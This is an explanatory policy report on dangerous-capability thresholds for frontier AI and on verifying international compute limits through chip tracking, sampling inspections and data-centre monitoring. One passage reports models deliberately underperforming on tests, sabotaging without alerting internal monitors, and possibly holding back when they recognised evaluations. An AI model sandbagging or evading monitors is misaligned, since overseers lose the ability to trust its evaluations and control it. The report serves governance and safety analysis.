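In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. Eight months later, two models beat a much harder network in every attempt.

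Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders watched the network or responded to the intrusion. A Windows feature that protects login secrets was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup let the models make their connections appear to come from inside, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, had no real users, and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

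AISI regards the results as showing the models' minimum abilities, because it thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British business networks by themselves. His reading seems fair, because the lack of defenders is a serious gap in the test but many real organisations don't have good defenders either.

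The evidence on biology is less direct. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes independent tests on several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. On difficult questions about practical virology, a version with some safeguards off scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts with doctorates. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored only about three percentage points lower than that version, and the newer model did worse on some other biology tests. SecureBio concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was not a distinct step up in ability.

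These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure its knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. They also compare the model with experts, while the High threshold is based on comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. A model that answers laboratory questions better than most virologists would probably help a novice, but the novice would still have to carry out the work.

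Testers disagreed about how close GPT-6.2 Astra was to the Critical level in biology. Mowshowitz reports that an outside company, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while two leading experts thought the model was generally weak at coming up with threats. He suspects that it recognised the tests and held back. OpenAI did not rate it Critical, but had begun preparing for a model that would reach that level. Some of OpenAI's newer tests involve original research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, which it can't have learned from the internet.

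OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement include finding out why past experiments failed, writing faster programs for its chips, and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. These are real parts of AI research, but doing them well doesn't show that a model could run a research programme.

OpenAI has no separate tracked category for escape from control, but some of its other results are relevant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model stayed within its permitted tasks more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to do badly on a test without getting caught, it succeeded, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. Its ability to evade control had therefore grown, while its measured tendency to do so had fallen. The fall is less certain than the growth, because a model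 that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

### Why an absolute threshold moves

Better defences can make a model less dangerous without changing it. In the invented example above, a model that raised each group's chance of success by 0.9 percentage points caused 900 expected deaths a year. Suppose companies selling made-to-order DNA start checking orders for dangerous sequences, and this stops nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The same model would then cause 90 expected deaths a year, below the limit of 100. The capability threshold could therefore rise from 0.1 to 1 percentage point.

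However, DNA screening has to work against someone who has the model. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could get around the screening methods that DNA companies use, and the version without safeguards scored 69.8%. A regulator who raised the threshold because of screening would therefore be relying on a defence that the model might weaken.

Software is a more hopeful case, because a fix can protect every user who installs it. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI also rates as Critical, to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed them as serious and began releasing fixes. Researchers also used the model to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, 588 of them previously unknown.

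These discoveries protect only those who install the patches, and many organisations are slow to install them or run old systems that no longer receive them. Haigh advises patching within hours and replacing internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor. He expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027, so defenders may not have long to prepare.

A threshold might also need to fall if, for example, more people want to carry out attacks or new tools let a model do more with the same skills. Whoever sets an absolute threshold therefore has to keep checking whether it still corresponds to the same level of danger.

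### Vague thresholds and interested parties

Critics object that these thresholds are too vague to constrain AI companies, and that the companies wrote the thresholds themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, concedes that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave each developer to judge how much uplift is acceptable. Raman and colleagues describe governments' plans to set their own thresholds as a challenge to the industry's self-imposed limits.

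One argument for thresholds is that even a vague limit set in advance is better than none. Koessler and colleagues point out that once a company has an expensive finished model, it has strong reasons to decide that the risk is acceptable. A published threshold makes that decision harder. They admit that it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of risk, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk society should accept.

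OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra supports both sides. The company rated its own model Critical, a level no earlier model had received, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, which must have been costly. But it decided for itself when those protections were good enough, and it released the model two days after announcing the rating.

Outside testing helps developers find and fix weak safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests for help with evading DNA screening when an outer layer of safeguards was off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with all safeguards on had blocked every such request throughout, but the weakness would have mattered if someone had bypassed the outer layer.

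Vague wording also matters less when a model is far from the threshold. People can disagree about what "hardened" means and still agree that GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a protected network in every attempt, is dangerous without its safeguards. The wording matters more in biology, because the available tests don't directly measure what a novice could do. Rival governments would need more precise thresholds than companies now use, since each would suspect the other of interpreting vague terms in its own favour. They would still have to decide whether to trust each other's test results.

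## Why is a rule easier to verify when it covers only the most capable systems?

Governments that don't trust each other's test results may still be able to count each other's chips. So far, the most capable models have generally come from the largest training runs, which use huge numbers of AI chips. A few factories make those chips, and the companies that train leading models put them in a few very large data centres. Inspectors enforcing a relative rule can therefore focus on developers with that much hardware, while those enforcing an absolute rule may also have to look for people with much less hardware.

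The weakest part of this argument is the link between compute and capability. MIRI's *Summary*, a short 2026 overview of Scher and Thiergart's paper, describes that link only as a tendency. The rest is about physical objects and is firmer. Anyone with a dataset or an algorithm can copy it, but a chip is in only one place at a time, and a government can restrict who buys it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that inspectors can measure a chip's speed and memory, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

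### Where the chips are

Epoch AI looks for large AI data centres using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. It finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At the end of May 2026, seven sites each had computing capacity equivalent to at least 300,000 H100 chips.

| Site | Owner | Users | Capacity in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
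| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 560,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| Pryor (North) | Google | Google DeepMind | 310,000 |

Six companies owned these sites, all of them in the United States, and seven developers used them. That is a reasonable estimate of how many companies could train a model at the largest scale, though a company may use only part of a site for a training run or combine several sites.

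The sites have grown since then. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts in November, Colossus 2 at 946 and Stargate Abilene at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 had more computing capacity than New Carlisle despite its lower power capacity, and the most of any site, because sites differ in how much computing they get from each megawatt. About four in five of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The sites' existence is not in doubt, though, and Epoch AI, a small research institute, found them without any government's help.

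Smaller sites are much harder to find, especially those under 100 megawatts. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that the sites it was tracking in March 2026 had the capacity of 5.2 million H100s, or 26% of the world's 20.2 million. It also thinks few of the missing sites are larger than those it has found. The database has since grown to 99 sites, which Epoch AI says can supply their computers with a total of 15.7 gigawatts. So in early 2026 outsiders could name most of the largest sites with some confidence, but had not located about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. This is good evidence for Scher and Thiergart's remark that verification is easier if only the most capable systems matter.

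Fewer sites also means fewer governments to persuade. Scher and Thiergart point out that if only a few countries have enough chips for a forbidden activity, only those countries have to join an agreement. At present, this could produce a one-sided treaty. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's. If a treaty covered only sites above half a million H100s, inspectors might have nothing to visit in China. American negotiators would probably want a lower limit, or a rule that adds together all the sites one developer uses.

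### Three steps for checking a limit on training

Suppose two governments agree to ban training runs above some compute threshold. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors first locate the AI chips, then rule out the sites that couldn't support such a run, and then check what the remaining chips were doing. A higher threshold reduces the work at every step.

To locate the chips, inspectors start from each government's declaration and visit a random sample. They can install cameras and watch the exits so that nobody moves chips out between visits. New chips are fairly easy to follow, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones and inspectors can record each chip as it leaves. The machines that print the finest circuits also have few suppliers, so for some years a government would struggle to build a secret chip factory. It is harder to track the millions of chips that companies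 sold before anyone kept a central register, because they look much like other computers from a distance and are difficult to find once lost.

With a high threshold, the chip register can have some gaps. The world's AI chips are equivalent to 20 million H100s, so inspectors who missed 1% of them would miss the equivalent of 200,000. That is far too few to match a developer with a million or more, but 200 times as many as someone would need for a 1,000-chip run.

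Governments can also search for undeclared data centres, and large ones are easier to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts. About 500 data centres in the world could already supply more than 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt site doesn't stand out. At the same rate, a million H100s would need about 1,200 megawatts, more than any AI site Epoch AI has found. Newer chips get more computing from each megawatt, which makes every site easier to hide, but a site with a million of them would still be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart think a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, though they consider even that less reliable than tracking the chips.

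The second step, excluding sites, begins with the type of chip. Scher and Thiergart use the definition in US export controls, which leaves out most ordinary processors and most gaming graphics cards. This removes most of the world's data centres, since AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use in 2024. Inspectors can then exclude sites with too few AI chips for a forbidden run.

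The threshold determines how many chips count as too few. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) studies rules for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It suggests that governments could set the limit at hundreds of thousands of chips, because the leading developers were close to that scale in early 2025. A much lower limit might force inspectors to monitor small computing clusters and even personal computers, which would be expensive and intrusive.

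Inspectors then have to find out what the remaining chips were doing, since a chip that runs a finished model can usually train one too. They could find out by reading all the code, but few governments would allow it. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a record of all the work its chips do and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can. The operator passes if the unconfirmed work is too small to include a forbidden training run.

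Suppose, for example, that a site's chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP during the period in question. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator can leave almost 10% of that unexplained. If the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, it has to explain more than 99.9%. (If there are several such sites, the limits have to be stricter, because someone could combine the unexplained time at all of them.)

Even honest records are unlikely to be that exact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might truthfully declare a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is five times the size of a run at the lower threshold, but a twentieth of the size of a run at the higher one.

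Inspectors can confirm a declared run by repeating small, randomly chosen parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. This takes far less computing than the original run. However, the operator has to hand over code and model weights, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and nobody has yet built a data centre that rival powers would both trust with them. A higher threshold at least means that fewer operators have to hand over their code and weights.

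A less intrusive option is to limit how fast chips can communicate. During training, large numbers of chips constantly exchange results, whereas a few dozen to a few hundred chips can run a finished model by themselves. Inspectors could therefore divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think existing networking equipment, cameras and visits would be enough to do this, without access to code.

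The method is much better at preventing large runs than small ones. If a leading developer trains a model on a million chips for three months, one group of 128 similar chips would need nearly 2,000 years to do the same computing. For a run that takes 1,000 chips three months, the group would need only about two years. The limits would also hinder some legitimate work, such as running video-generating models. Better methods of training over slow connections could make the limits useless.

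### How many chips inspectors have to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip, so they would have to choose some at random. Suppose a fraction f of all chips takes part in a forbidden run, and that inspecting one of those chips always reveals it. The chance of picking a chip that isn't involved is 1 − f. The chance of doing so n times in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching the run with n inspections is:

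chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of detection, n must be about 3/f. The figures below assume there are 10 million chips in the world.

| Chips in the forbidden run | Share of all chips | Inspections for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10% | about 30 |
| 100,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Catching a run a thousand times smaller takes about a thousand times as many inspections. The table probably understates the number of inspections needed, because the real stock of chips is larger than it assumes. In January 2026 the stock exceeded the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), although there were fewer physical chips because one new chip can do the work of several H100s. With a stock of 20 million chips, catching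 a run on 100,000 of them would take about 600 inspections.

The number of inspections needed depends on the run's share of all chips, and the largest runs have been growing along with the total stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that if trends continue, the largest run could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s within two years. Inspectors looking for runs of that size would need few inspections even if there were many more chips.

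The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that inspecting a participating chip always reveals the run. If it does so only one time in ten, inspectors need ten times as many inspections. They also need a complete list of chips, because they will never pick one that isn't on it. Unless the chip keeps some record of what it did, they have to examine it while it is working on the forbidden run.

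In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes such a record. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep enough information about each training run to show where those weights came from. Inspectors could visit later, pick chips at random and compare the snapshots with the developer's account. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a large undeclared supply.

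In Shavit's calculation, as in the simple one, the number of chips that inspectors have to sample falls as the training run gets larger. Inspectors can still detect frontier runs with few samples, even when several owners pool their chips. The main uncertainty is whether the software could withstand tampering by a government that owns the chips.

### Combining several kinds of check

Baker and colleagues assume that any single method might fail, and look for ways to combine them. They describe six largely independent layers of checks:

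- security features inside the AI chips that record what the chips do
- separate devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

If governments built it fully, each layer could check compliance on its own, but together they make cheating much harder. If three layers each have a 50% chance of missing a violation and fail independently, all three will miss it only 12.5% of the time. One layer can also expose an attempt to defeat another. For instance, a government that wants to disable its chips' security features needs engineers to do it, and one of them might talk to an inspector.

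Adding layers helps less if they all watch the same places. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened, confirming that it followed the rules, checking that known sites did no undeclared work, and checking that there are no hidden sites. A cheat needs to get past only one of these. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation at a known site but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, a sensible cheat will build a hidden site, and the chance of detection will be 20% even if inspectors add more sensors at the known sites.

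Several of the layers work much better against large projects. The published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they leave out many people who build and maintain the data centres. Any of those people could expose a violation. A government that needs only a small team can choose its most loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may weaken this check on large projects by taking over more of the engineering, although people would probably still build the data centres and run the organisations.

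Sensors have a similar weakness. They measure only roughly how much work a chip is doing, so a small project can fall within the margin of error. Reducing the error might take one sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. If inspectors care only about very large projects, one sensor per rack of computers might be enough.

Baker and colleagues think that only two of the six layers, the features inside chips and the devices that read data between chips, might also work for rules about running a frontier model on a small scale. Both need a lot of development. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and fixing a design flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. The strongest versions of the data-reading devices would require companies to redesign the equipment around the chips.

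A treaty about the largest projects could start with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which governments already know how to use. These might not be enough, since nobody knows how reliable they would be against a determined state. Baker and colleagues say governments will need substantial progress on the technical layers before they can be confident even about large projects. A treaty that also covered small projects would depend on those layers from the start.

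### Training across many sites

The main objection is that a large training run doesn't have to happen in a large data centre. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer whose run needs 100,000 H100s could divide them among 20 sites with 5,000 each. If inspectors ignored sites with fewer than 10,000 chips, they would miss all 20.

Google has already trained Gemini models across more than one data centre, though these were large sites with fast connections between them. Spreading a run over smaller, more distant sites is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart think a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating could easily accept a cost increase of, for example, 30%.

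Today's concentration of chips may therefore be misleading. Companies build enormous data centres because that is the cheapest and most convenient way to train, and they have had little reason to hide. MIRI's summary notes that monitoring only large sites would give cheats a reason to use small ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that recent progress has made large training runs across many small sites feasible, though the loss in efficiency generally grows with the size of the run. It recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and requiring owners to register their clusters.

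This is a serious problem for the second step, in which inspectors exclude sites with too few chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that it may be difficult to exclude even sites with hundreds or a few thousand AI chips. A relative definition doesn't avoid the problem, because someone could train one of the world's most capable models across sites that each look unimportant.

Spreading a training run over many small sites weakens random inspections less, provided that inspectors choose from a list of chips rather than a list of large sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the 20 sites together still have 100,000 chips. If the world has 10 million, that is 1% of them, and about 300 inspections still give a 95% chance of catching the run. Inspectors would have to travel more but wouldn't have to check more chips. This is a strong argument for tracking chips instead of data centres, as Scher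 and Thiergart recommend. Baker and colleagues likewise expect whistleblower programmes and the tracking of chips from factory to disposal to keep working when developers spread training this way.

If a government keeps its chips off the list altogether, inspectors have to find the sites themselves. A relative definition still helps here, because the government needs more sites. Suppose the leading developers train on a million chips, and spreading the work across many sites takes 30% more chips. A government that wanted to match them in secret would need 1.3 million chips, or 260 sites with 5,000 each. A run that takes 100,000 chips in one place would need only 26 such sites.

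If each hidden site has an independent 1% chance of discovery, inspectors would find at least one of the 260 sites 93% of the time, but at least one of the 26 only 23% of the time. In practice the chances wouldn't be fully independent, since a government that hides one site well will probably hide the others well too. But it would also have to obtain 1.3 million chips, more than 6% of the world's supply, without anyone noticing.

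Inspectors enforcing a relative rule can therefore tolerate more missing chips and less precise records than those enforcing an absolute one, even if cheats spread their training out. But they may not be able to ignore small sites, which would have reduced their work the most. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough in favourable conditions, but they think inspectors will more likely have to monitor much more than that, especially as time goes on.

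## How do the two definitions drift apart as AI gets cheaper?

Inspectors will have more to monitor over time because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Meanwhile, the leading developers keep spending more. A rule based on the most capable models therefore applies to larger and larger training runs, while a rule based on a dangerous-capability threshold has to cover models that more and more people can afford to build.

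### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how a developer's spending turns into a model's performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The developer spends i dollars on training. The function f_h gives the number of operations this money buys, which depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a gives the performance p that the developer can get from those operations, which depends on the developer's algorithms. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as an error rate, and the model assumes that the developer has enough training data.

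Both functions improve over time. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

Suppose a developer has to spend $1 million this year to reach some level of performance. Next year, the same money will buy more operations, and better algorithms will get more out of each one. Someone with a bit less than $1 million will then be able to reach that level too, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The developer who still spends $1 million will get a better model than before, which they call the performance effect.

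They illustrate this with a large investor that tries to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As training gets cheaper, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual can train such a model, the other two have much better ones.

Pilz and colleagues don't give dates for this, but newer estimates allow a rough guess. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. Together, these would cut the cost of that capability about 15-fold a year.

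Suppose the large investor spends $1 billion to reach Capability X. At that point, the company has $10 million and the individual has $10,000. If their budgets stay the same, the company will reach Capability X after about 1.7 years and the individual after about 4.3 years. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, an older estimate, they will take about 3.1 and 7.7 years. Either way, when the company gets there, the large investor's $1 billion will buy a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start.

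In practice, the cost of the largest training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year, which widens the leaders' advantage. Leading developers also keep many of their best methods secret, and some design their own chips. But people don't have to train a model themselves if its developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models are only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

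Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large investors' models, so they conclude that overseeing those investors helps with the most severe risks, "at least for a time". They note that some specialised models are an exception. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute for GPT-3. Similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

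### Thresholds that move in opposite directions

Suppose that in year 0 a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that this is also the size of the largest training run. (The first known model above this level was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025.) Let a be the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed each year, and g the factor by which the largest run grows. After t years:

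compute needed for the capability = 10²⁶ ÷ aᵗ

largest training run = 10²⁶ × gᵗ

The largest run is then (a × g)ᵗ times as big as the run needed for the capability. Older estimates put a at about 3 and g at about 4. The current trend for g is 5, and Ho's best guess for a is 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The results after three years are:

| Estimates used | Compute needed for the capability | Largest run | Ratio |
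|---|---|---|---|
| Older: a = 3, g = 4 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,700 |
| Current: a = 10, g = 5 | 10²³ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 125,000 |
| Slow progress in methods: a = 2, g = 5 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1,000 |
| Fast progress in methods: a = 50, g = 5 | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 16 million |

On current estimates, a compute threshold would have to fall a thousandfold in three years to keep covering the dangerous capability, but rise 125-fold to keep up with the largest run. By then, a threshold that stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP would cover models with less than a hundredth of the leader's training compute, but miss a dangerous model trained with 10²³ FLOP. Developers could also keep improving their models while staying just under the threshold, because by year 3 a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 10²⁹ FLOP with the methods of year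 0.

The difference is also large when measured in chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, estimates that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, the largest run in year 3 would need a million H100s for about 20 weeks, while 16 H100s could train a model with the dangerous capability in 10 weeks.

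We can use the same rate to calculate how many years it will take until a small group of H100s could train a model with the capability in three months. In year 0, training it in that time takes about 12,000 H100s.

| H100s available | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 16 | 9.6 years | 6.0 years | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
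| 1 | 13.6 years | 8.6 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

Faster chips would shorten these times. They would lengthen because training a large model on very few chips is difficult, and methods probably can't keep improving at the same rate until a single chip is enough. The top row needs the least extrapolation, and it already presents a problem for inspectors. On current estimates, the run could need only 1,000 chips in about a year, and finding a run that small would take tens of thousands of random inspections.

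### How reliable the growth rates are

The growth of the largest training runs is the better measured of the two rates. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, which would make the largest run 64 to 216 times as large after three years. This fits other trends, because spending that grows 3.5-fold a year on chips that improve 49% a year would buy about 5.2 times as much compute each year.

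Growth may slow, though. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI points out that the top developers have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that this can't go on indefinitely. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 3, it would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by the autumn of 2026. The largest known run is still Grok 4, from 2025, at half that size. Either growth has already slowed or the developer of a larger run hasn't published enough for anyone to estimate its compute. The second is quite possible, given the gaps Costa found.

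Estimates of progress in methods vary much more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used 231 models and considered only pre-training, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each of several levels of capability, he estimated how fast the compute requirement fell by drawing a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, he expected a decline of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

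Ho acknowledges weaknesses in such estimates, including his own. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models, and one such line implied progress of 30,000-fold a year. Some methods assume all developers are equally efficient at any given time. A critic calculated that this assumption might have made one of Ho's estimates up to nine times too high. Developers also train models to do well on popular tests, which can make progress look faster than it is.

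Some of the measured progress may help only developers who are catching up. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. But distillation needs a more capable model to imitate, so it makes an existing capability cheaper without helping anyone go beyond it.

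*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold over the period it studied. Improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold and accounted for most of the progress there. This is roughly what Pilz and colleagues would predict. The leaders stay ahead mainly by using more compute, and matching what they could do a few years ago takes far less compute than it once did.

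Some improvements also seem to help large runs more than small ones. In experiments Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If most improvements are like this, people with few chips will benefit less than the tables above suggest. However, these experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Ho calls it heroic to extrapolate from them to runs of 10²³.

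A compute threshold is therefore much harder to adjust under the absolute definition than under the relative one. Suppose regulators lower the threshold threefold a year, but methods improve tenfold a year. After three years, someone could train a dangerous model with a thirty-seventh of the compute the threshold allows. A threshold tied to the largest training run doesn't depend on an estimate of progress in methods. Regulators need to know only the size of that run, and their error is likely to be smaller.

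The largest training run doesn't always produce the most capable model, but a threshold set far enough below the largest run can still cover that model. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute, so a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would have covered it.

### How many models each threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that are widely cited, expensive, popular, historically important or the best at something. Their forecast has five steps:

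1. They project the total compute that the world will use for AI. It grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of one forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical trend (6.3-fold).
2. They assume that developers will use 40% of this to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other work.
3. They assume that each year's largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute.
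4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. About 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and about 9% to those within the next factor of ten.
5. They draw models at random until each size group has used up its share, and repeat the whole simulation 1,000 times.

The table shows their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

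| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end** | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| **Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end** | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| **New models within a factor of ten of the largest run** | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals and the last counts only each year's new models, so comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the difference. But the number of new models above 10²⁵ FLOP also rises, from about 22 in 2025 to about 48 in 2028, while the number near the largest run stays about the same. An agency enforcing a frontier-connected threshold could therefore keep the same number of staff, whereas one enforcing a fixed threshold would have to keep hiring.

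This stability comes largely from the third and fourth steps. Let T be the total training compute in a year and s the largest run's share of it, so that the largest run takes sT. Models within a factor of ten of it use about 0.9T between them, and a typical one takes about 0.32sT. The number of such models is therefore roughly:

0.9T ÷ 0.32sT ≈ 2.8 ÷ s

The number of models near the largest run doesn't grow with total training compute, because T cancels out. There will be about six if the largest run uses half of all training compute, and nearly 60 if it uses a twentieth. Kumar and Manning's forecast is steady because they assume that this share, s, will stay in the same range until 2028.

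In the past, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run has been less steady. The database has 7 for 2020, 19 for 2021, 16 for 2022 and 11 for 2023. The number shows no upward trend over those years, although the total above 10²⁴ FLOP rose from 0 to 19.

Kumar and Manning tested their method by retrospectively forecasting the counts for 2020 to 2023, and all the real figures fell within their 90% intervals. They had used data from the same years to build the forecast, which makes this weaker evidence. Their median forecast of 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024 is a fairer test, and Epoch AI had counted 24. By April 2025, the count was about 30, including two above 10²⁶. At that pace, there would have been roughly 45 by the end of 2025, and the median forecast was 45.

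The forecasts for 2026 are harder to check because so few developers now publish enough to estimate their compute. A separate forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), gives similar numbers. It projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and competition, and more than 200 by 2030. It also projects only 11 new models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, but 56 in its most aggressive scenario, so a frontier-connected threshold wouldn't guarantee a small group.

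Both forecasts probably undercount models at thresholds far below the largest training run, because the database leaves out many small models. When Kumar and Manning assumed that smaller models get a larger share of compute, their median forecast for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 rose from 165 to 359. They also did not count versions modified by other companies, which some laws may cover.

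Lowering the threshold to keep up with a dangerous capability would bring in many more models. In May 2025, at least 324 models had probably taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train, which is the amount the capability in the worked example requires after three years. Most of these models are presumably harmless, because their developers used older and less efficient methods. As the threshold falls, it covers more old models that were never dangerous, and regulators would need another way to exclude them.

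### What an agreed cap does

Pilz and colleagues say that large investors keep their lead as long as there is no ceiling on performance. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. The leaders can hardly improve on that, so everyone else catches up. A treaty that stops the leaders from training better models would create the same kind of ceiling.

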